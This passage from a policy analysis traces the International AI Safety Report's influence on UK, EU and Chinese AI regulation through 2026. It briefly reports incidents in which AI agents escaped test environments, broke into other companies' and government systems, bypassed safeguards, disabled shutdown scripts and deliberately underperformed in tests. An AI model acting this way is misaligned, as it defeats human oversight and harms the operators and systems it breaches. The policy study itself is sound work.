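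The government does have some relevant powers. According to Rough, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, though they had not used this power by October. A Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was also before Parliament. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says the bill will toughen security rules for essential services, extend them to data centres and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These rules apply to organisations that are likely to be attacked, and cover frontier AI developers only incidentally.

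Meanwhile the case for a law grew stronger. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, concedes that the 2024 promise "leaned heavily on hypothetical future AI capabilities", at a time when the best systems could barely search the web on their own, but argues that AI has since become powerful enough to warrant regulation in its own right. Successive editions of the Report support at least the claim that AI has become more powerful, since they document growing capabilities and firmer evidence of misuse. Over the same period, the government's commitment to legislate became vaguer, even though it was funding the Report.

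### What ministers cite

British ministers have cited the Report by name mainly when launching it. Kyle's letter from DSIT to the chair of the Commons science committee, dated 29 January 2025, begins with the government's "bold new AI blueprint to accelerate growth". He calls the Report a landmark for international collaboration and expects policymakers worldwide to use it, but he does not suggest how British policymakers might do so or mention the promised bill. In a UK government press release the same day, he said that "safety must be baked in from the outset" and, oddly for a review of risks, that the Report would give decision-makers the evidence they needed "to seize the opportunities of AI". Kyle used the Report to support a general approach, growth with safety built in, rather than any particular measure. In the foreword to the 2026 edition, Narayan emphasises trust and adoption and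 uses the Report in much the same way.

The table sets Kyle's letter beside four later official texts on AI.

| Text | Purpose | Evidence given | Does it name the Report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, January 2025 | To send MPs the 2025 edition | The Report | Yes |
| Twycross, July 2025 | To explain the refusal in Paris and promise legislation | None | No |
| Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, 7 September | To tell Parliament about the summer's incidents and the government's response | AISI's tests and the incidents | No |
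| Narayan, 23 September 2026 | To keep the options on regulation open | None | No |
| Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026 | To propose an international agreement | AISI's advice and talks with AI companies | No |

Narayan's statement of 7 September is the most detailed of these. He told Parliament that, according to AISI's tests, the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. He described incidents in which AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself had gone beyond what their operators intended. He wrote that if AI advanced faster than the means of controlling it, it could pose "a significant risk to public safety and national security". In response, he put £115 million into two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and the other on handling incidents with AI agents. He did not propose a law on frontier AI, and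 he undercut the case for one by adding that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. He traced AISI to the commitments made at Bletchley but did not mention that the Report also began there.

Answers to Parliament follow a similar pattern. Three weeks after the 2026 edition came out, Lloyd was asked how the government was keeping up with more autonomous AI, and began the written answer with AISI's evaluations (Lloyd, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The following month, Lloyd also began with AISI when asked about the UK's role in international AI safety governance, where one might have expected the Report to come first. In a Lords debate on AI risks in January 2026, Lord Leong opened the government's reply with a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026).

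Ministers have good reasons to prefer AISI's work, and little need to cite an international literature review when they have a new result from a British institute. AISI tests particular models, sometimes before release, while each full edition of the Report reviews published research. In April 2026 AISI showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, as saying that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute.

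### What Parliament relied on

MPs and their researchers had no department to promote, but they also made little visible use of the Report. In the online summary of her Library briefing, Rough explains that people still disagree about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. This is also one of the Report's main findings, but Rough links the point to a paper by the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, and the summary does not mention the Report.

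The science committee that received the 2025 edition from Kyle wrote to Narayan in September 2026. Its letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), first discusses how several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July.

A month later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, opened a long-term inquiry into AI. The committee explained in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that it was responding to whistleblower testimony, the resignations of safety experts and warnings from security officials. The inquiry's first witnesses were former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind gave evidence next, followed by AISI and government officials.

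The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first findings, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November, five weeks after that hearing. The evidence of danger in the opening pages is recent and mostly spoken. The committee cites its own witnesses for the claim that frontier AI is advancing faster than people can manage its risks, and MI5's annual threat update from October for the claim that criminals and other rogue actors are interested in AI. In the summary, the members point to agents that had broken out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards, but do not mention the Report. They discuss AISI as an institution worth protecting rather than as a source of test results.

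The committee found ten gaps in British policy. The UK has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. The government has no statutory right to access models, and developers' safety claims do not have to be independently verified. Controls on how developers train, contain and use models internally are insufficient. Developers do not have to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model or report incidents afterwards, and the government has no power to restrict or halt a deployment. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, better routes to liability and redress, and more protection for whistleblowers.

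Some of these ideas, such as incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, are already law in California. The 2025 edition of the Report also mentions evidence of safety before release, but the idea is too common for the overlap to show the Report's influence.

The committee praised AISI's work as "invaluable" but explained that it could not replace a law. AISI is not a regulator, and voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or learn about an incident. It also does not guarantee that anyone will act if AISI's safety assessment differs from the company's. The committee proposed combining targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

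### An international agreement first

On the same day, the committee issued a call for evidence on how the UK could help secure "a global convention on AI safety and security" in 2027, when it will hold the presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham had already said he would use the presidency to seek a global agreement on AI, with the UK as an honest broker (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). When the Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins asked which aspects of AI security would take priority, the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore gave few details and promised full ones after the G20's Miami summit (Collins and Elmore (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

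Burnham supplied some of them on 30 November, when he proposed a "Manchester Compact" to a committee of senior MPs. He wants countries to agree that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript of the exchange, Byrne (2026) suggests that these principles echo his committee's report. Independent verification and incident reporting do appear in both, though Byrne has an obvious interest in making the comparison.

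As evidence, Burnham read from a letter that the AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) had sent him the day before. AISI believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, a passage quoted in Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026). The Report's 2025 edition similarly concluded that no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. AISI also provides the Report's secretariat, so the overlap is unsurprising and does not show whether AISI influenced the Report or the Report influenced AISI. Some of the letter's evidence, such as OpenAI's estimate of the value of its research agents' work in September 2026, was too new for either edition.

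The committee's convention and Burnham's compact may differ. A convention is normally a treaty that binds the states that ratify it, whereas Downing Street did not specify in its announcement whether the compact would bind anyone. Either would need support from governments that may not give it. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, argues that the UK can lead on global guardrails against loss of control but needs the support of the United States and China. In September, Stan (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, relayed news reports that the White House had urged the rest of the G20 to be "hands off" about any new global rules. To join either agreement, the US would have to accept common safeguards, though it declined to put its name to the International AI Safety Report, which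 makes no recommendations.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the UK government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. The argument for this order is that companies develop and release the most powerful models mostly outside the UK's jurisdiction. The drawback is that other governments can delay British legislation indefinitely by failing to agree. The committee warned that each of its five approaches has limitations if pursued alone, and recommended a strategy that covers all of them.

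### Did the Report take the place of a law?

A sceptic could see the Report as part of a long British habit of studying frontier AI instead of regulating it. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the UK responded to ChatGPT by setting up an institute and hosting a summit but, unlike the EU, did not regulate how companies develop frontier models. The Report came out of that summit. Given the small size of Mila's contracts, a sceptic could also see it as an inexpensive way for the UK to appear serious about safety.

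However, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had commissioned the Report, and work on it was under way, before Labour promised its law. Ministers have since explained the delay by citing innovation and the need for a global approach. None is on record as saying that legislation had to wait for Bengio's findings, whereas California's governor had asked to wait for better evidence. AISI is a more plausible substitute for a law, since ministers mention it so often when MPs and peers ask what they are doing about the risks. Even that answer had become less convincing by September 2026, when, as Stan reports, Narayan called testing "good but clearly insufficient".

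On the more generous reading, the UK maintained expertise and attention until politicians wanted them again. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. If so, it is worth paying for experts while few politicians are interested. By October 2026 AISI had more than a hundred technical experts, according to Narayan. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted from *The New York Times*, describes the institute as a model for other countries. Burnham credited Sunak with founding it and called it "a global asset".

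This is good evidence that AISI is valuable, but weak evidence that the Report is. Running the secretariat may have helped some AISI staff keep up with research abroad, and the Report gave the government a continuing link to foreign scientists and officials. But when Burnham wanted to know how worried he should be, he turned to AISI and the heads of AI companies. AISI may have made a law seem less urgent while also preparing the government to act quickly, but there is little evidence that the Report did either.

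Narayan's example of the factory inspectors also supports the committee's case for a law. The 1833 Act that created the inspectorate gave inspectors the power to enter mills, whereas AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

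## The European Union: rules for general-purpose AI during a turn to competitiveness

When the 2025 edition of the Report came out, the European Union already had a law that covers frontier AI, which the UK still lacks. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply a year later. Meanwhile, EU leaders were promising to make Europe more competitive. They dropped one proposed AI law and postponed a large part of the AI Act before companies had to comply with it. They kept the general-purpose AI duties on schedule. These duties are the part of the Act closest to the Report's subject, and Yoshua Bengio helped to write the guidance for them.

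### One law abandoned, another delayed

On 11 February 2025, the day J. D. Vance spoke in Paris, the European Commission adopted a work programme that withdrew the AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive* (2025), the directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation, by reducing what they had to prove and letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. At the Paris summit, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of the need to "cut red tape" and announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. Mondaq (2025), a legal news service, links the withdrawal to this change of direction.

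The connection was probably weaker than the dates suggest. The Commission's stated reason for withdrawing the proposed liability directive was "No foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP (2025), an association of privacy professionals. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* (2025) says that EU governments had shown little interest in the directive from the start, and that some people doubted it was needed once the EU was extending its product liability law to software. The Report does not recommend liability rules, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of what the Commission thought of it.

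The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, was a bigger retreat. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). That was six days before most of the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or banks use to assess borrowers, were due to apply. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports that the rules for stand-alone systems will now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. For AI built into products such as medical devices, they will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

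According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the official reason for the delay was that companies did not yet have the technical standards and guidelines they were supposed to have before the rules applied. One could accept this argument without disputing the risks. The Omnibus also made some rules stricter. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models.

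### What the AI Act means by systemic risk

The AI Act regulates most AI according to its use. This works badly for general-purpose models, because their developers cannot foresee every use, so the Act has a separate chapter for them. All providers of these models must document them and respect copyright. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market, and could spread widely.

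The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below that level, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. In a statement on the *Safety & Security Chapter* web page, run by the AI safety non-profit Future of Life Institute, the experts who drafted the EU's guidance said they expected the heavier duties to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

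The Report and the AI Act use "systemic risk" for largely different subjects. In the Report, it means harms that come from society's widespread use of AI, such as job losses and dependence on a few companies. The AI Act's term covers some dangers that the Report classifies under malicious use or malfunctions, including weapons and loss of control.

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of these models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models against theft and attack. Because the article is only a few lines long, the Commission appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice, whose final version came out on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, describes the Code in *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) as the default way to show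 compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though it must still obey the Act.

### From identifying a risk to reporting it

The safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, turns Article 55 into a procedure. A company first writes a framework that explains how it will manage systemic risks. Before it releases a model, it then goes through these steps:

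1. **Identify.** The company must always examine four specified risks and look for others. For cyberattacks, it might imagine a criminal gang using the model to find flaws in a power company's software.
2. **Assess.** It gathers outside evidence, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Testers must try at least as hard as a likely attacker would to draw out what the model can do, and must reduce the chance that it underperforms on purpose. Independent evaluators must normally test it too.
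3. **Set limits.** The company defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one the model has not reached, and explains which risks it would accept. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests or safeguards prove weaker than they seem.
4. **Mitigate.** If a risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model, and then repeat the assessment.
5. **Report.** The AI Office receives a report on the model by the time of its release, although it can allow a company acting in good faith up to 15 more working days. For a company's most capable models, an update is normally due every six months.

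The third step is the weak point because each company sets its own limits. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, called for companies to use a fixed and comparable scale where possible, but the final text does not repeat this. Two signatories could therefore reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models and both follow the Code, if they justified their limits to the AI Office.

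The deadlines for reporting incidents are firmer. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. If an AI agent escaped from a test and seriously breached another company's systems, its developer would have five days to report it, even if nobody was hurt. California's law usually would not require a report in that case.

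### Thirteen chapters and four risks

The Report's 2025 edition has 13 chapters on particular risks. Four of them correspond to the risks that every signatory to the Code must examine. Several others correspond to examples on a longer list in the Code, which companies must draw on when they look for further risks.

| Risk chapter in the 2025 edition | Treatment in the Code's safety chapter |
|---|---|
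| Harm to individuals through fake content | An example to draw on: child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images |
| Manipulation of public opinion | Always examined, as "harmful manipulation" |
| Cyber offence | Always examined, under the same name |
| Biological and chemical attacks | Always examined, together with radiological and nuclear attacks |
| Reliability | A possible source of other risks |
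| Bias | An example to draw on, as a risk to non-discrimination |
| Loss of control | Always examined, under the same name |
| Jobs | Not named; "economic security" comes closest |
| The global divide in AI research | Absent |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | Partly covered, through concentration of power and critical infrastructure |
| Environment | An example to draw on |
| Privacy | An example to draw on |
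| Copyright | Absent here; the Code has a separate chapter on it |

None of the four compulsory risks comes from the group that the Report calls systemic. The strength of the evidence does not explain the choice either. Like California's legislators, the experts required companies to examine loss of control, a risk researchers disagree about, but left fake intimate images, which were already hurting people, in the longer list. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, objected that risks "more grounded in recent evidence" would probably get too few resources.

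The best defence of the Code's choice is that the Act tells companies to look for risks specific to the most advanced models. Older and smaller models can also make fake images, so other laws may suit that problem better. The Code also openly favours precaution, and its signatories recognise that the precautionary principle is important where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. This nearly settles the evidence dilemma in favour of acting early. But precaution is an old principle of EU law, and the experts had used much the same wording in their draft a month before the 2025 edition appeared.

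The Code's definition of loss of control is also broader than the Report's. It covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and it does not require that control be very hard to regain. When the Commission convened its scientific panel in October 2026, it called that summer's events incidents of loss of control, a description that is easier to defend under the Code than under the Report.

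### Where the drafts name the Report

The experts published three drafts before the final Code. Two of them cite the Report by name, for different purposes.

| Version | Main risks | Named use of the Report |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Six | None in the list of risks |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Five | The interim report, as evidence that a risk is widely recognised |
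| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Four | The 2025 edition, for two definitions |
| Final safety chapter, 10 July 2025 | Four | None |

The citation in the second draft is the more important one. The experts listed their considerations for choosing the main risks. One was that a risk should be "sufficiently recognised in major international frameworks", and they gave four examples: the interim report, a G7 code of conduct, a report by a UN advisory body and an OECD paper. An official draft of regulatory guidance thus cited the Report as part of the reason for its choice of risks. Even California's law, which repeats some of the Report's wording, does not cite the Report as a reason for its choices.

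However, all five risks appeared in some form in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), before the experts published that consideration. They may have had the interim report in mind from the start. The first draft's term for the weapons category, "dual-use science risks", is almost identical to a heading in the interim report. Or they may have chosen the risks for other reasons and found international support for them afterwards.

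The AI Act is a more likely source. The European Parliament approved it in March 2024, two months before the interim report came out. Recital 110, in the Act's explanatory introduction, already mentions weapons, cyberattacks, problems of control, discrimination and disinformation, and credits international approaches with identifying such risks. The final Code cites that recital as a basis for its list.

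The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) no longer included the consideration or its four examples. The experts explained that such practical considerations might change and might depend on a company's circumstances. They now cited the 2025 edition, but only in the glossary, to define models as "fully open" or "open-weight" (available for anyone to download). The final glossary omits those entries, so the last citation is gone too. The final text instead describes models whose parameters are publicly available for download.

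There is no sign that anyone objected to the Report. Citing a publication that changes every year can be awkward in a legal document, though the experts did use some outside sources. The final chapter gives a report by RAND, an American research organisation, as an example of security guidance, and mentions the international network of AI safety institutes.

### The same people wrote both

The Commission appointed Bengio to chair the working group on technical safeguards while he was finishing the 2025 edition. A different group, under Matthias Samwald, was responsible for identifying and assessing risks, so the list of risks should not be attributed to Bengio. He could still influence the whole text, because the chairs presented the drafts together.

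His vice-chair, Daniel Privitera, had helped write the interim report that Bengio chaired. According to the 2026 edition, Privitera was also special adviser to the Report's chair from February to July 2025, while the experts were finishing the Code. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report who had also helped write the interim report, was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright.

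This makes it hard to measure the Report's influence. If governments had never commissioned it, Bengio would still have known the research and worried about loss of control, and the Commission might still have appointed him. The Code's requirement that safeguards withstand attempts to get round them matches a finding of the 2025 edition, but it also matches what Bengio and most other specialists already believed.

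The Report may have helped indirectly by making Bengio a more obvious candidate for chair. He had just led a review backed by 30 countries and the EU, which would have reassured officials who wanted someone governments trusted. The Commission says it chose the chairs for their expertise and independence, and there is no evidence on whether the Report influenced the choice.

The third draft, published six weeks after the 2025 edition, restored the Report's term "loss of control" for a risk that the second draft had called "loss of human oversight". This isn't clear evidence of the Report's influence, because the experts had already used the term in November and attributed its return to feedback that it was clearer. The AI Act may even have influenced the Report. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, as the Act's definition already did, although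 there is no direct evidence that Bengio's team took the idea from the EU.

### Beyond the Code

References to the Report by name are harder to find elsewhere in the EU's institutions. The Joint Research Centre (the Commission's scientific service) and the European Parliament's researchers publish so much on AI that a footnote citing the Report could easily go unnoticed. Such a footnote would also show less about the Report's reception than the drafts do, since researchers routinely cite the main reviews in their field.

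The Report's absence from the statement that Bengio and his fellow chairs issued with the final Code is more surprising. The chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and praised how the UK's AI Security Institute recruits experts. They also complained that it was "nobody's job" at the office to follow developments at the frontier of AI and consider what they meant for its work, and proposed a new foresight unit to do this. They did not suggest that the Report, which reviews the same developments every year, could meet part of that need. Bengio may have been reluctant to promote his own work, or the chairs may have thought that a regulator needs faster and more specific advice.

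In July 2026 the EU called at the United Nations for an independent scientific baseline on AI. Both the Report and the new UN Panel were meant to provide something of this kind, so the call supports the idea behind the Report but not necessarily the Report itself.

### Whether a law in force protects the science

The EU's experience partly tests whether law can protect scientific findings from a change of political mood. The Commission withdrew the liability directive, which was only a proposal. The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules, which were law but mostly did not yet apply. The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. The new timetable for high-risk systems concerns chapter III of the Act, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas. The duties for general-purpose models are in chapter V, so the delay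 does not affect them.

The whole AI Act had been in force since 2024, so being in force was not enough to protect rules from delay. Companies were already complying, which seems to have helped, but there are other explanations, and three cases are too few to tell which mattered. The duties on systemic risk apply to only a few companies, while the high-risk rules apply to businesses and public bodies across Europe, so many more organisations had a reason to ask for a delay. The Code was also ready before the model rules began to apply, whereas the standards for high-risk systems were late.

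The EU signed the Paris statement, which described only threats to information integrity as a risk. But five months later the Commission published a Code that requires signatories to examine the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The law required officials to produce guidance on systemic risks, and the experts had to base it on the Act whatever the theme of the latest summit. This is good evidence that a law can keep a subject on the agenda, but much weaker evidence that a law preserves the Report's influence, since most of these risks were in the Act before the Report existed.

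The protection was also uneven. Bias lost more of it than loss of control did, although bias is among the better-documented risks in the 2025 edition. Large-scale discrimination was one of the main risks in the first two drafts of the Code, but the experts dropped it from the main list in March 2025. They explained that other laws dealt better with some of the risks they had considered, and named the EU's data protection law, its rules for online platforms and the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems. The Omnibus has since delayed the high-risk rules in those chapters, which include requirements meant to prevent biased decisions about jobs and credit.

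The surviving rules will still need new evidence, because the Code's list of risks dates from July 2025. The chairs proposed a review about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. When companies look for further risks, they must take account of relevant information from international initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for that purpose. If the AI Office endorsed the Report, its findings could again inform this process without any change to the law.

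## China: continued backing and similar risk categories

China has backed both full editions of the Report, including the one the United States declined to support, but Chinese officials hardly ever mention it. Chinese regulators and Communist Party writers describe many of the same dangers as the Report. These include loss of control, which the Paris and New Delhi statements left out, although China supported both. Participants at a Brookings discussion in July 2026 said that the Report's risk categories appear in Chinese AI law, but the Chinese texts support only the weaker claim that the categories are similar.

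### China's part in the two editions

China nominated Yi Zeng to the panel for the 2025 edition, and he was still listed among Bengio's advisers in July 2025. Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, but he is not an official of a ministry that regulates AI. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both professors at Tsinghua University, were senior advisers to both editions. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, helped write both.

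Some of these people would probably have helped Bengio whatever their government thought of the Report. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, Yao and Zhang had started a series of scientific meetings on AI risk with Bengio and Stuart Russell in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit.

Chinese companies have become less involved. The AI developer Zhipu reviewed the 2025 draft, but Bengio and colleagues list no Chinese firm among the industry reviewers of the 2026 edition. This is a weakness because, by the report's count, almost a quarter of 2024's notable models were Chinese (Xu, 2026, *Experts examine AI's potential risks*).

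No Chinese minister wrote a foreword to either edition, and no ministry appears to have commented on them. The closest thing to an official comment is Xu's article in *China Daily*, a state newspaper. Xu counts China among the countries behind the 2026 edition but does not mention the American refusal. Among scholars, Liu and Yuan (2026) discussed the findings in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, written for an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai.

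### Fu Ying's remarks in Paris

Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs and ambassador to the UK who now works at Tsinghua, joked about the Report's length in Paris while on a panel with Bengio at a Tony Blair Institute side event. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, she thanked him for a "very, very long" document and said she had not finished the Chinese translation, which ran to about 400 pages. "TL:DR" may be somebody else's summary of this remark.

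Fu Ying's own account, in Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance at the Paris AI Summit* (2025), is more respectful. She says that the Report "received much attention in China" and that Chinese scientists broadly agree with foreign colleagues about AI safety. She singles out a line about how the decisions of societies and governments will determine AI's path, a safe choice because people can agree with it without accepting any particular risk. She was speaking as a former official, so neither the joke nor the praise is the Chinese government's view.

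Fu and Bengio disagreed more seriously about open-source AI. She argued that people can find and fix problems more easily when they can see how a system works. Bengio replied that criminals can misuse open systems, though he conceded that it was easier to spot safety problems in China's DeepSeek than in ChatGPT. Seven months later, Chinese experts acknowledged the same concern in official guidance, warning that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from open-weight models. Chinese companies were releasing many of these models by then, so the experts had reason to raise the subject without Bengio's prompting.

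### Three groups of risk in each

That guidance was the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025. TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, issued it with the national computer emergency centre, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Experts from universities and from companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed. The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would.

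The first version, from September 2024, divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those posed by its application, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). Version 2.0 added a third group, "derivative" risks, meaning the wider consequences of using AI. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps all three.

The Report also sorts risks into three groups, and the Chinese framework added its third eight months after the 2025 edition. The timing is weak evidence that TC260 borrowed the grouping, because the interim report had already used three groups in May 2024, four months before TC260 chose two. The contents of the groups also differ.

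| Group in the Report | Closest group in Framework 3.0 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Application risks | TC260 includes accidents with AI agents and robots |
| Malfunctions | Inherent risks | TC260 includes attacks on models, poisoned data and foreign export controls |
| Systemic risks | Derivative risks | TC260 includes AI escaping human control, which the Report treats as a malfunction |

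The International AI Safety Report sorts risks by how harm comes about, while TC260 sorts them by where they originate. The two schemes overlap a good deal, as would be expected of any two sensible lists of AI risks.

Loss of control is a closer match, but China's concern about it predates the 2025 edition. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the 2024 framework raised the possibility that future AI could obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0 added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence. Both versions came out after the interim report, but also after the Bletchley Declaration, in which China and the other signatories named problems of control.

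The shared phrase "loss of control" is weak evidence too. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) notes that Chinese writing on AI had no established definition of it. In ordinary Chinese, the term can mean either that a machine stops following its rules or that people lose command of it. Neither sense requires control to be hard to regain, but the Report's definition does.

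Version 2.0 covers other risks that are also in the 2025 edition, including job losses and terrorists using AI to learn about biological and chemical weapons. Version 2.0 also recommends "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. But it credits the framework series to the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of version 3.0, gives the same origin.

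TC260 also does not name the Report in the preface or governance principles of version 3.0, although it calls for research towards shared rules on catastrophic risks in those sections. A box on unexpected behaviour describes models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately did worse in tests, or broke out of isolation into real systems. TC260 attributes these cases only to industry reports.

The framework's categories overlap with the Report's, but it does not attribute them to the Report. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) records a stronger claim from the Brookings dialogue. Participants said that the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk "appear in Chinese AI law" and were driving further work on tracking risks. The summary does not name the speakers or the law. If they meant the framework, it is guidance rather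 than law, and its categories are similar to the Report's but not the same.

China's further work on AI risks can be traced to its own framework without assuming that the Report played any part. Ten days after version 2.0 of the framework came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that the committee has since set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab. At its first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for ways to recognise other countries' test results.

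The only clear citation between the two documents is the Report's reference to China's Framework 2.0. According to Xu, the 2026 edition highlights the framework for its guidance on classifying and countering risks, and also highlights voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies.

### Stronger language in November 2026

On 3 November 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The agency does not appear to have cited the Report or any other risk assessment. Sun Xiaobo, a foreign ministry official, had already told a UN meeting in August that China was accelerating its research into a broader AI law.

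*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further in describing the danger. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing (2026) wrote on 16 November that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing also warned that during an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in AI's abilities, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the warning eleven days later in a shorter article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026).

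According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that Qing does not call for slowing AI down.

Qing gives no source for the warning, or for the essay's descriptions of faked recordings of politicians and AI-assisted attacks on cities' water and power systems in 2026. The essay credits data only to the World Bank, whose figures on inequality show that a few rich countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the venture capital. Party writers can evidently cite a foreign institution when its numbers suit them, so a general reluctance to use foreign evidence does not explain why the Report is absent.

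A July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website helps explain the alarm. Zhong (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame for AI possibly getting out of control?"), responds to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Zhong relies on OpenAI's own disclosure, warnings from Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that people lose control of AI completely. Hinton is a senior adviser to the Report, but Zhong quotes a talk he gave in Shanghai. Zhong also gives the opposing view of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who thinks that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong does not use the Report as a source for this disagreement, though it would have been a good one.

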